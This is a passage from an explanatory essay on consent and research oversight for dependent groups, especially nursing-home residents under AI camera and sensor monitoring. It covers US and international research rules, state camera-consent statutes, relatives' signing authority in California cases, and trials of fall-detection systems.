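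Under the proposal, if a resident who lacked capacity objected to a minimal-risk study, researchers could include her only if the study offered her a direct benefit or monitoring that her well-being required, and if both her representative and a court agreed. If the research was riskier and offered her no benefit, researchers could not include her over her objection.

HEW never adopted the proposal. Many respondents objected to the auditors and advocates, presumably because they thought these roles unnecessary and burdensome, according to *History of Regulatory Efforts in the United States* (1998), a draft appendix for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president. HHS later cited "a lack of consensus" and judged that the general regulations were good enough. The research-ethics scholar Robert Levine blamed HEW for departing from what the national commission had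 recommended.

Patricia Backlar, a member of the later commission, gave another reason in *Protect research subjects who have mental disorders*. The proposal covered "institutionalized" people just as American psychiatric hospitals were sending their patients back into the community. This is a reasonable explanation for psychiatric patients, but it explains little about nursing homes, where people with dementia continued to live.

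As a result, nursing-home residents have no subpart of their own. The Common Rule lists people with impaired decision-making capacity among those who may be vulnerable to undue influence, and it requires "additional safeguards" for them without specifying any. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *An Overview of the Issues* called this unsatisfactory, and some evidence supported that view. A federal committee reviewed eight studies from the early 1990s that involved adults of uncertain capacity. In four, the participants underwent diagnostic imaging that could not benefit them, and the committee found no discussion of their capacity to consent and no evidence that suitable surrogates had given permission.

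States differed in how they filled the gap. According to the draft history, most states in 1998 had no rules specific to research on people with mental disorders. Washington had a ranked list of relatives who could consent to research on a person's behalf, while Delaware barred researchers from approaching patients in state mental hospitals about drug studies if the patients could not understand what consent meant.

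There is a reasonable case against reviving the 1978 text unchanged. Many people with a mental disorder can make their own decisions, and the National Bioethics Advisory Commission worried that rules tied to a diagnosis would stigmatise them. A modern version would be better if it covered anyone who lacks capacity for the decision and depends on the institution hosting the study. It would still make sense to keep the auditor and the advocate.

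### Employees and university students

Employees and adult students have no subpart of their own either. They aren't on the Common Rule's list of people vulnerable to undue influence, which mentions children, prisoners, people with impaired capacity and the economically or educationally disadvantaged. The list is illustrative, so a board can treat warehouse staff as vulnerable to pressure from their manager, but it doesn't have to. Nor does a union have to agree to the research. Employees and students otherwise rely on the general requirements that researchers minimise coercion and that refusing carries no penalty.

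The exemptions give employees a little more protection. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour are usually exempt from full review, for example if the researchers record nothing that readily identifies anyone, or if a leak would not damage people's employability or educational advancement. A survey that recorded pickers' names with their opinions of their supervisor could fail both tests, and would then need at least a limited review of its privacy protections. Most university students are adults and consent for themselves, but a seventeen-year-old student counts as a child under Subpart D if local law sets the age of consent for the study's procedures at eighteen.

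### Who can open the door to a study

International guidance is more explicit about dependence. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's guidance on medical research, says that if a potential participant depends on the researcher, someone independent of that relationship should seek her consent. Researchers may consult families or community representatives, but they can't enrol a person capable of consenting unless she freely agrees. A person who can't consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit her or carries minimal risk and burden, and researchers should respect her dissent. The declaration also treats leaving vulnerable groups out of research as a possible harm. This is a useful corrective, because testing a fall camera on students doesn't show whether it works for people with dementia.

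The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published its current guidelines with the World Health Organization in 2016. CIOMS discusses nursing-home residents and prisoners together, as people with few options in a confined setting, and suggests including an advocate for them in the ethics committee's review. It also recognises that employees and students may agree because they hope for favour or fear retaliation. For a waiver of consent, CIOMS also requires that the research have important social value, a condition the American rule lacks.

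The Ottawa Statement of 2012 covers cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole groups to one treatment or another. For example, they might put a sensor system in twenty care homes and leave twenty others as they are. Asking each person for consent can be awkward in such a trial, but the Ottawa Statement does not allow a gatekeeper, such as the head of a home, to consent on their behalf. A gatekeeper with legitimate authority may permit the group to enter the trial, and researchers should get that permission if the trial substantially affects the group's interests. A resident council might help researchers understand what residents care about, but that wouldn't be consent either.

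Under the Ottawa Statement, an ethics committee can still waive individual consent if the trial is not feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. The trial can then go ahead without anyone's consent, but the committee has to justify the waiver openly. This matters because a manager's signature could otherwise easily be mistaken for the residents' agreement.

The table shows the US rules for non-exempt, HHS-funded studies in which the board has not waived consent.

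| Group | Who consents | Who must also agree | What is forbidden | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-home residents | The resident, or her legally authorised representative if she lacks capacity | Nobody | Loss of care or other benefits for refusing | An ordinary review board |
| Hospital patients | The patient, or a legally authorised representative | Nobody | Loss of care or other benefits for refusing | An ordinary review board |
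| School students | One parent, or both for riskier research that won't benefit the child | The child, if able to assent; an advocate is also required for some wards | Treating silence as assent | An ordinary review board, plus the health secretary in exceptional cases |
| Prisoners | The prisoner | HHS, on whether the study is of a permitted kind | Other kinds of study; advantages that cloud judgment; any effect on parole | A board with a prisoner or prisoner representative, then OHRP |
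| Employees | The employee | Nobody | Any penalty for refusing | An ordinary review board |

### The bedroom camera as a study

Suppose a university wins federal money to find out whether the camera in the shared bedroom shortens the time residents spend on the floor after a fall. The care home agrees to host the study. (If the home simply bought the camera, that would usually not count as research.)

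The review board would have to consider including someone who knows about people with impaired capacity, and a member who worked for the vendor could not vote. The board would also look at why the researchers had chosen care-home residents. That choice is easy to justify for a study of falls, because falls are common among them, but harder if the main purpose is to supply the vendor with clips, since residents would then be useful mostly because they are always available.

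Both women would be research subjects. The Common Rule covers anyone whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains, including information about behaviour in a place where she can reasonably expect not to be recorded. The roommate would have to consent for herself. If she refused, the researchers would have to keep her out of the footage or leave the room out of the study. The daughter could consent for her mother if the law let her agree to the study's procedures. If no law covered the point, she could consent if institutional policy accepted her as a proxy outside research. A power of attorney that covers monitoring may not cover research on the footage.

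The researchers would struggle to get a waiver. The risk may not be minimal, because few healthy people sleep under a camera that other people can watch. The second condition is a bigger obstacle, because asking two women and a daughter is practicable. Randomising whole homes would change little, since someone still has to install the cameras one bedroom at a time. The manager's permission would give the researchers access to the building, but it would not replace consent for the people being recorded.

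The mother then objects by hanging her cardigan over the lens. The Common Rule has no specific provision for an adult who objects after her representative has consented, but the board could add one as a safeguard, and both the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki would support it. Under HEW's proposal, if the risk was minimal, the camera could have stayed on only if her daughter and a court both agreed, and only if it was expected to benefit her directly or her well-being required it. If the risk was greater, the camera would also have had to be unavailable outside research. The vendor sells it to anyone, so in that case it would have had to be turned off.

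The consent form would have to disclose whether later studies might use the footage after the researchers removed anything that identified the women. It could not contain the arbitration agreement. If the vendor released an update that made the camera track how the women walk, the researchers could not turn on the tracking until the board approved it, unless they needed it to remove an immediate hazard.

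## Why is using an AI system usually not treated as research on people?

Suppose the university's grant falls through and the care home buys the cameras itself. The same cameras and software monitor the two women for falls at night. Privacy law and care regulation still apply, but the home no longer needs a review board's approval, and the research rules no longer require anyone to ask either woman whether she agrees.

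The reason is how American rules define research. Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which roughly means knowledge that holds beyond the place where it was gathered. The definition depends on the project's purpose and doesn't mention risk or how dependent the affected people are.

### One camera, two routes

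OHRP has applied this definition to quality improvement, meaning a hospital's efforts to provide better care. Its guidance isn't binding and is older than the current Common Rule, but the office still stands by its general approach. The research rules don't apply to a project if it isn't research, doesn't involve human subjects, or fits an exemption, or if HHS doesn't support it and the institution hasn't otherwise agreed to apply the rules. The guidance applies to the camera roughly as follows.

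| What happens in the care home | Is it research on people? |
|---|---|
| The home buys the cameras and counts falls to manage its own care | No |
| The home brings in an untested camera, partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works | Possibly, even if it also hopes to improve care |
| The manager plans to publish an article about the cameras | Not for that reason alone, though a project can also be research if nobody plans to publish |
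| The vendor studies clips that the home recorded for care, and can't readily identify anyone in them | No, because the people in them don't count as human subjects |

OHRP's examples of ordinary quality improvement involve practices with a track record, such as a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and a widely accepted test of capacity. An AI product may have no such record when an institution buys it, but the purchase counts as research only if the institution is also trying to produce evidence. A home that installs an unproven camera and never checks whether it works is therefore outside the research rules, while a home that tests the camera properly may come under them.

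Universities' guidance can strengthen this effect. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists random assignment, a fixed protocol, commercial funding and more than minimal risk among the signs that a project has become research. The University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* extends OHRP's reasoning to education, so a school could treat a new AI tutor as quality improvement too.

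The FDA uses a different definition for the products it regulates. That definition, which Marshall University lists alongside the HHS one, covers any experiment that involves a "test article" and human subjects, and doesn't mention generalisable knowledge. If the fall camera counts as a medical device, a vendor that tests it on residents at its own expense may need a review board. But a home that buys a finished product for ordinary use usually isn't conducting an experiment, so the FDA's definition doesn't apply.

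### The Koko test

Koko is an online service where people in distress exchange messages of support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. GPT-3 drafted replies, and the people offering support could edit them before sending. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times halved. Koko dropped the feature anyway because, in his account, the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

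Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in, that users knew about it, and that Koko collected nothing that could identify them. Critics answered that a review board should have reviewed it first.

The point about identification would not have settled the matter under the federal definitions. UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* explains that people also count as human subjects if an investigator gathers information about them through an intervention, and sending someone a message drafted by AI is plausibly an intervention. It is harder to say whether Koko was seeking generalisable knowledge. But Koko was a private service, so the Common Rule would not have applied in either case unless it had federal support. Koko's test was unusual because the users were in distress, but its method was ordinary.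 According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, users of social media platforms don't consent to tests that compare messages and rarely know about them.

### If the risk is the same, should the protection be?

A care home can install the same camera over a resident's bed as part of a study or as an ordinary purchase. If the risk to her is the same in both cases, it seems that her protection should be the same too. This parity argument applies well beyond care homes. *Terracotta*, which describes software for classroom experiments, points out that a teacher who tries something new is already running an uncontrolled experiment, and that the pupils run the same risk of worse teaching as they would in a controlled one.

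People who accept the argument can conclude either that institutions should face stricter rules when they deploy a system, or that researchers should face looser ones when the risk is low.

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody would reject the argument itself. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* summarises their view that the goal of an activity determines its ethical standards. A doctor tries to do what is best for the patient, while a researcher tries to produce knowledge for future patients, and a randomised trial may conflict with what an individual needs. Doctors' loyalty partly protects patients in ordinary care, but research subjects need another form of protection.

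This is a good defence of doctors, but it applies much less to most institutions that deploy AI, because they lack the loyalty to the individual that would justify lighter rules. A home that buys cameras so that it can employ fewer night staff, or a prison that scores phone calls, is not choosing what is best for a particular person. A vendor that trains its next model on residents' clips is working for future customers, much as a researcher works for future patients. So if Miller and Brody are right about goals, people should probably get more protection from some uses of AI than they do now.

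A study and ordinary use also carry somewhat different risks. A camera that a care home buys can run for years, and the home may use what it records to make decisions about the resident. A study ends, and a board has approved who may see the footage, but the study may use an earlier and less reliable version of the software.

### Asking less of low-risk research

*An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) makes the best-known case for loosening the rules. Such a system constantly studies its own routine care and uses the results to improve it. Faden and her colleagues were worried about cases like a programme to prevent bloodstream infections in intensive care, which had saved thousands of lives. Concerns about research oversight nearly stopped its expansion, while about thirty thousand Americans a year were dying unnecessarily from such infections.

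Faden and colleagues would stop sorting projects into research and care. They would judge anything that aims to learn from health care or health information by seven obligations. These include respecting patients' rights and dignity, respecting clinicians' judgement, giving each patient optimal care, avoiding imposing nonclinical burdens such as a loss of privacy, and addressing unjust inequalities. Another requires clinicians and institutions to keep learning.

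The seventh and most contentious obligation is that patients must contribute to the learning. Patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' information, so they owe something similar to future patients, even if they paid for their care. This duty has limits. For example, patients should normally accept reviews of records that don't identify them, but they don't have to join a randomised trial of a new device, which would still need their express consent.

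The bedroom camera would probably still need consent under this framework. Faden and colleagues would let staff decide how often to repeat a simple laboratory test without asking, because few patients have important values at stake in that decision, unlike a decision to put a camera over their bed. The framework is less clear about what the daughter should do, because it extends the duty to contribute to surrogates but also relies on them to protect the patient's interests. A daughter who believes she has a duty to give researchers her mother's clips may not protect her mother very well.

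The duty to contribute is also harder to defend for people who can't leave. Faden and colleagues argue that patients in a learning health care system must take part in learning activities as a condition of being patients there, but a prisoner can't choose another system. A resident also doesn't owe much to a vendor that keeps what it learns and sells it back to care homes. Califf, Faden and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems* that insurers, data brokers and makers of health apps now do much of the learning, often outside research oversight and mainly to guide business decisions. They also found that neither HHS nor the FDA had explained whether or when low-risk studies of already licensed treatments, built into ordinary care, count as minimal risk.

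Other writers have rejected the distinction between research and practice without wanting less review. *What makes public health studies ethical?* accepts that oversight is often too bureaucratic but opposes exempting studies from ethics review. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* proposes separate committees for quality improvement, with oversight that weighs the risk to participants against the duty to improve care. Kass and Faden themselves later argued, in a passage quoted in *Genomic testing in healthcare*, that research ethics relies too heavily on consent to show respect for patients. They also want institutions to discuss their learning activities with patients, be open about them, and act on the results.

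Faden and colleagues are surely right that we shouldn't simply extend research review to all care. But the rules could be stricter for some deployments and looser for some research. Software that secretly scores people who can't refuse it needs a review board even if nobody intends to learn anything from it, while a hospital comparing two reminder emails hardly needs one, whatever it plans to do with the results.

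### Why experiments attract more objections

People also seem to dislike tests, which gives institutions another reason to deploy systems without testing them. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, and others that the director would put them on posters. The rest read that the director would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to the badge or the poster. The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74.

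None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but people objected to this mainly when they read about an experiment. In the four studies whose written comments Meyer and colleagues coded, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of people who read about a single policy. Health care workers disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

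*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) argued in reply that this pattern can arise even if nobody minds experiments. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each a problem for 30% of diners, but serving one or the other at random is a problem for 60%. An experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes less. Meyer's participants had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired up their answers statistically. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, and the aversion disappeared. They didn't reanalyse the hospital scenario but thought it was flawed, because only participants who rated the experiment learned that the director had two ways to save lives and was giving each patient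 just one.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of the five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the less-liked policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, although 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

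People may also be more willing to run an experiment than to approve of one. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) tested this in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, using a German programme that helps low-income households replace old fridges. In one group, 39% judged a randomised test the most morally appropriate option. But in another group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test. So did 67% of a small sample of policy experts. Participants had a chance to earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information.

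The aversion therefore seems real but limited, and none of these studies asked people about experiments on themselves. The aversion may still affect what institutions do. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies find it easier to launch a large-scale programme with uncertain effects than to introduce it gradually so that researchers can study it.

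These findings don't show whether to tighten the rules for deployment or loosen them for research. Someone who realises that she objected only to the experiment could drop her objection or ask why nobody sought consent for the badge. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before an institution imposes an untested policy. But in her slides for the talk *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer argues that organisations with "captive audiences", such as schools and governments, often have a duty to experiment. Her argument is persuasive for a hospital choosing between badges and posters, but more troubling for a prison, because the Belmont Report warned researchers against choosing people just because they are easy to reach.

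### What deployment could borrow from research

Independent review could extend fairly easily to the riskier AI systems. A body with no stake in the purchase could examine a system before an institution starts using it. OHRP already lets one board review a study for many institutions. Similarly, a single review of a fall-detection camera could cover every care home in a chain, as long as someone checked local differences such as shared bedrooms.

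A minimal-risk test could exempt purchases such as software for planning staff rotas from this review, while still requiring it for a bedroom camera. The test should measure risk against the daily lives of healthy people, as the prisoner rules do, rather than against life inside the institution.

Stopping rules may be the most useful practice to borrow from research. In many clinical trials, researchers decide in advance what results would make them stop early. A care home could likewise commit to removing its cameras after six months unless residents were spending less time on the floor after falls, or sooner if false alarms were waking them every night. Without such a rule, a system can easily stay in place because nobody has a reason to remove it.

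Other protections depend on a study being able to do without any particular person. Researchers can leave out everyone who refuses, but a prison that monitored only the calls of volunteers would miss the prisoners it was most worried about. Parole boards must ignore whether a prisoner took part in research, but that rule wouldn't work for software meant to inform parole decisions. Research subjects can also stop taking part at any time without penalty, which a school couldn't promise a pupil if the homework, the marks and the teacher's feedback all went through the same AI system.

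## Who may agree to AI monitoring of a nursing-home resident?

Several American states have written detailed consent rules for cameras that nursing-home residents or their families put in residents' rooms. Relatives usually want these cameras because they worry about neglect or abuse. *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space* (Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, 2019) describes Mary Ann Papp, a 75-year-old in a Minnesota nursing home who developed a serious foot infection in 2017. Her daughter thought the staff were ignoring her concerns, so she installed a camera in the room. According to the family's complaint, staff unplugged the camera and turned it away from the bed while they cared for Papp. Her son-in-law bolted it to the furniture. The state health department ruled that the family could use it.

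Families have good reasons to want a camera. About half of American nursing-home residents have dementia, and researchers believe that abuse of people with cognitive impairment often goes unreported. If a resident can't remember or describe what happened to her, a camera may provide the only evidence. Homes have little incentive to report abuse by their own staff, and regulators struggle to punish a bad home because a fine leaves less money for staff and a closure forces residents to move.

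It is less clear that cameras prevent abuse. Levy and colleagues found virtually no research on the question, and *Ethical Tensions in the Use of Real-Time Location Systems in Dementia Care* (Liougas, Grigorovich and colleagues, 2026) still found no empirical evidence that surveillance deters abuse or neglect in care homes. The case for a camera is therefore strongest when a family wants evidence about a particular worry, as Papp's daughter did. Relatives can also intrude on a resident's privacy. Nina Kohn, the elder-law professor, asks readers of The Star to imagine their landlord or their children watching them in an intimate moment, even if they appeared only as a stick figure.

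### What Minnesota and Rhode Island require

Minnesota passed a statute two years after the Papp ruling. Suppose the shared bedroom is in Minnesota and the daughter, not the home, buys the camera. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, she would have to go through these steps:

1. Her mother's medical professional determines that her mother currently can't understand and appreciate the nature and consequences of electronic monitoring. Otherwise only her mother can consent.
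2. The daughter shows that she is her mother's guardian, her health-care agent or someone her mother has designated in writing. Being the next of kin isn't enough.
3. Someone asks her mother whether she wants the monitoring. The daughter explains what the device is, what conditions her mother could set, who might see the recordings, and that she can decline all recording.
4. If her mother declines in words, by a visible sign or with a communication aid, the daughter can't consent for her.
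5. If her mother doesn't object, the daughter signs a form that records when someone asked her mother, who was present and where the daughter's authority comes from.
6. The roommate consents in writing, or her own representative does so after the same steps.

In Minnesota, a resident who lacks capacity can block the camera by objecting, but her agreement isn't required. If she says nothing, her daughter may consent for her, whereas the American research rules don't accept even a child's silence as assent. But Minnesota is stricter than those rules when an adult objects.

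The statute is less clear about an objection made after consent has been given. It lets a resident ask at any time to have the camera turned off, and it prohibits obstructing the camera only if neither the resident nor her representative has given permission. The mother may therefore hang her cardigan over the lens. It's uncertain whether this would cancel her daughter's consent, but it probably should, since doing the same thing a week earlier would have prevented her daughter from consenting.

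The roommate can refuse the camera or agree to it with conditions. She might prohibit sound or live broadcasting, or require that the camera be off while she dresses or her partner visits. If she refuses, the home must offer to move the person who wants the camera to another shared room, if one is available. If there is no space, the home must reconsider the move every two weeks. It doesn't have to provide a private room to someone who can't pay for one. If the roommate withdraws her consent and nobody disables the camera, the home must remove it.

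The home can't turn a resident away or retaliate against her over her decision, and a contract can't override these rights. A family that fears retaliation can run the camera for up to 14 days before telling the home if they send the consent form to the state's long-term care ombudsman. But the fine for a home that ignores a correction order is small, at most $500 per violation.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Consent to electronic monitoring*, in force since January 2025, has nearly the same steps. One difference is that the representative, who is probably the person who most wants the camera, must personally ask the resident whether she consents. Neither state's consent provision specifies whether the representative should decide by substituted judgment or best interests.

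### When the home installs the system

The Minnesota statute covers monitoring that a resident or her representative conducts, and it does not affect electronic monitoring of health care that other law allows. Rhode Island's consent provision also refers to a "resident conducting electronic monitoring". These steps therefore don't clearly apply if the home buys the cameras. Minnesota's definition covers only devices that capture, record or broadcast sound or video, so it would probably exclude a radar or mattress sensor, no matter who installed the sensor.

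A daughter who puts one camera in her mother's room needs the roommate's written consent, but a company that puts sensors in every bedroom may not need it. This difference is hard to defend, because the company has far more power over both residents than the daughter does, and it keeps the data.

Levy and colleagues found no federal law on cameras in residents' rooms, but federal regulations give residents of most nursing homes a right to personal privacy that covers their accommodation, treatment and personal care. California had guidelines for cameras that assisted-living facilities install themselves. The Star reports that laws in New York and several other states generally require a person's consent to monitoring in assisted living, but Kohn says facilities sometimes use the technology without a resident's informed consent.

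In England, the CQC looks for documented consent to cameras in private rooms. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Redbridge (22 010 576)* repeats the government's warning that cameras are no substitute for having enough staff. Northern Ireland's 2025 Adult Protection Bill has a part on regulating CCTV in certain establishments, according to the *Submission to the Committee for Health* (2025) by Care Protect, a company that has its own consent form for monitoring.

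The simplest improvement would be to apply Minnesota's steps to systems that homes install, and to extend them to sensors that don't produce video. Someone independent of the home should ask the resident, because the home wants the resident to agree. The Bristal, the Manhattan residence described earlier, already lets its residents opt in individually, which counts against an objection homes could raise, that they can't run a night-time safety system if any roommate can veto it.

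### One signature for every system

LeadingAge Illinois & Iowa, an association of organisations that care for older people, offers its members a template consent form for AI systems that homes install, *Artificial Intelligence Use Informed Consent* (2025). The home lists its AI systems on the form, and the signer chooses "Consent" or "Do not consent" once for all of them. The form has spaces below for a name, a signature and the signer's "Relationship to Resident".

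The table compares the template with the five elements of valid consent and the four permissions an institution may want.

| Element or permission | What the template provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A list of systems and a spoken explanation of what the AI and the staff each do | Specific risks, error rates and the names of companies that get the data |
| Understanding | Time for questions | A check that the signer understood |
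| Capacity | Nothing | A finding that the resident can't decide this for herself |
| Voluntariness | A choice to refuse | What care she gets if she refuses, and how she can withdraw later |
| Agreement | One choice and one signature | A separate choice for each system |
| Use of the system on her | Consent to AI in her "care and treatment" | Limits on where and when |
| Data collection | A promise to follow privacy law | What each system records and for how long |
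| Reuse of the data | Nothing specific | A separate question about training the vendor's software |
| Giving up legal remedies | Nothing | Nothing, since a consent form shouldn't ask for this |

The template's worst defect is that it offers a single choice covering every system on the list. If a home lists a bedroom camera, software that drafts care notes and a tool that predicts infections, a daughter who wants only the infection tool must accept the camera too or refuse everything. The home may also be unable to honour a complete refusal if its staff write everyone's notes with the same software. And because the template describes its list as "types" of systems, a home might replace a motion sensor with a more intrusive one and rely on the old signature.

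The template usefully requires a conversation, records which staff member held it, and gives people an explicit way to refuse. It also contains no waiver of legal rights. A home could fix most of the template's flaws by giving each system its own row with a separate yes or no, and by copying Minnesota's questions about capacity, objection and authority.

### What a relative's signature proves

A daughter would presumably write "daughter" on the template's last line. California courts have repeatedly held that stating a family relationship doesn't show that a relative has authority to sign for a resident. Those rulings concern arbitration agreements, but they depend on general rules about acting for someone else.

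Nancy Kinder broke her hip when she fell from a raised nursing-home bed that, she alleged, had no guard rails (*Kinder v. Capistrano Beach Care Center, LLC*, California Court of Appeal, 2023). When she sued the home, it produced arbitration agreements that her two adult children had apparently signed. Her son's were dated ten days after the fall. Above each signature was a printed certification that the signer had authority to act for her.

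The court held that the children's own statements couldn't prove their authority to sign for Kinder. The home had to prove that Kinder herself had said or done something to give it to them. The home argued that she had let her children sign and hadn't objected, but it had no evidence of this, and the court added that merely standing by wouldn't have been enough. Marriage doesn't by itself give a spouse this authority either. In *Valentine v. Plum Healthcare Group, LLC*, a husband had signed two arbitration agreements for his wife. The Kinder court cites the case as one in which a signature under a similar certification failed to bind the patient.

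In the Harrod case, Charles Logan's nephew was in a better position because Logan had appointed him as his health-care agent, and the dispute was about how far that authority went. Justice Jenkins compared California's health-care power of attorney with its standard form for property and legal matters. The standard form includes an optional power over "claims and litigation" that expressly covers arbitration, but the health-care law has no equivalent. A person could sensibly choose different relatives to handle her care and her lawsuits.

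Jenkins also noted that a facility may sometimes choose a surrogate for a patient who has no one else, and that this surrogate also makes "health care decisions". If those decisions included agreeing to arbitration, the facility could choose the person who gave up the patient's right to sue it in court.

Later cases show how much the wording of the document matters. In *Lombardo v. Gramercy Court* (FindLaw, 2024), a daughter held a power of attorney over her mother's property, banking, family maintenance and government benefits, but her mother had left "claims and litigation" unchecked. The daughter's signature on the arbitration agreement therefore didn't bind her mother. The home argued that courts should relax the rules because families routinely sign nursing-home paperwork, but the court replied that only the legislature could do that. In another case, which the law firm Severson & Werson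 summarises, a son held his mother's general power of attorney and a daughter held the one for health care. An appeal court reversed a ruling that only the daughter could sign the arbitration agreement.

None of these cases involved AI, but their reasoning can apply to the four permissions. California's definition of health care, like the one in the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, is probably broad enough to let an agent agree to fall alerts and the data collection they need. An agent's authority to agree to reuse is again more doubtful. Logan's document let his nephew release medical information, which a vendor might say includes video clips. But Jenkins described that power as one the agent has for performing his duties, and improving a company's software isn't one of those duties. An optional agreement to share the clips looks more like the arbitration agreement than a decision about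 care.

The arbitration cases reached court because a home wanted to enforce an arbitration agreement against someone who was suing it. When a daughter's consent to a camera is invalid, the home has no reason to go to court, and her mother may never know that there is anything to challenge. Homes should therefore ask for and read the document that gives a relative authority to consent before they start monitoring.

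### Agreeing before anyone knows whether it works

In March 2021, South Australia's health department began a year-long trial of AI surveillance in two homes it ran. The department identifies them as Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged-care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. The system used cameras and microphones to detect falls, screams and calls for help. It sent possible incidents to an outside monitoring centre, which alerted staff. The consent process for bedrooms was fairly good. According to SEN News, residents could choose whether the devices in their own rooms were active and could change their minds at any time.

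The consultancy PwC evaluated the trial. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports from the evaluation that 41 of the 57 residents (72%), or their guardians, agreed to the bedroom devices. The other 16 residents went without them. The 72% figure is a poor guide to what residents wanted because it combines those who decided for themselves with those whose guardians decided.

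Over the year, the system produced more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could verify as real incidents, about 33 a day across the two homes. Many came from staff crouching. The vendor's system was given a new "sit fall" category to deal with this, but nurses often drop to one knee beside a resident, and the software mistook that for a fall too. The system detected 2% of real incidents at the start and 22% by the end. By then staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least once they didn't respond to a real fall.

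PwC found no evidence that the surveillance had made care better or worse. The Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* records that the trial cost A$839,564 and that the cameras stayed on the walls afterwards but were no longer operating.

The software is now several years old, and its error rates shouldn't be applied to current products, but false alarms still occur. Franciosi and Magtibay, in *Implementation and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision-Based Fall Detection Technology* (2026), surveyed staff at a 102-bed care home and a 50-suite assisted-living facility that used AI cameras showing residents as stick figures. Staff reported frequent false alerts, especially for people in reclined wheelchairs, and many disagreed that the system improved care. The survey measured staff opinions, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

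Evidence of benefit is mixed too. The Bristal's operator told The Star that falls had dropped by 40% since it introduced its system, but the figure is the operator's own, and other things may have changed over those years. In hospitals, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (2026) counted 17 falls among patients with AI monitoring and 20 in a matched group without it. Six of the 17 falls caused more serious injuries, compared with four of the 20, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few falls, the study can't rule out either a benefit or a harm.

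There is still a reasonable case for trying these systems. People with dementia fall almost twice as often as other older adults, and many falls have no witness, according to *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia* (Jones, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Two of the paper's six authors work for SafelyYou, which sells such a system. The most useful systems may also be the hardest to accept. According to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (2026), video and audio give the richest information about a fall but are among the most intrusive options, so developers are turning to radar, depth cameras and thermal imaging.

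A family can't weigh any of this without figures for that product in that building. A home should tell the daughter how many falls the system has missed there and how many false alerts it produces each night. If the home has just bought the system, it should say it doesn't know yet and ask her again once it has the figures.

### From one signature to continuing assent

In *Video surveillance in residential aged care* (2022), Dementia Australia objects to indefinite waivers that families sign on admission, because a resident's wishes and condition change. The charity also points out that people with dementia may forget they consented. Liougas and colleagues have since worked out a possible replacement for one-time consent. They studied tracking bracelets that show staff where each resident is, and combined events from an Ontario project into the story of a fictional resident, an 83-year-old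 gardener called Robert.

Robert has moderate dementia and likes to wander the building. An administrator asks his daughter to consent to a monitoring bracelet, and she agrees at once. At first he admires his "new watch". Later he starts pulling it off, and he frowns and shakes his head when staff put it back on. One afternoon he turns away, clasps his hands and flushes. The staff don't know whether his refusal or his daughter's consent should prevail. They calm him and fasten the bracelet around his ankle, where he doesn't notice it.

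The daughter had agreed because she thought the bracelet would make her father safer, but its call button didn't work and the system couldn't yet predict any decline in his health. The system could show staff where he was, including in his bedroom or bathroom. The home also hoped to use the data to plan care and to help researchers develop algorithms. Liougas and colleagues doubt that families and homes in this position clearly understand which part of the monitoring is care and which is research.

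In *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (2026), Liougas and Grigorovich argue for moving from one-time proxy consent to ongoing assent. A relative would still make the formal decision, but staff would regularly check whether the resident was comfortable. If the resident repeatedly refused the bracelet, staff would reconsider it with him and his daughter and look for alternatives. Liougas and Grigorovich say Ontario law already points this way, since substitute decision-makers must consider a person's current wishes as well as earlier ones. In practice, they write, homes often follow the relative's preference without checking whether it reflects the resident's.

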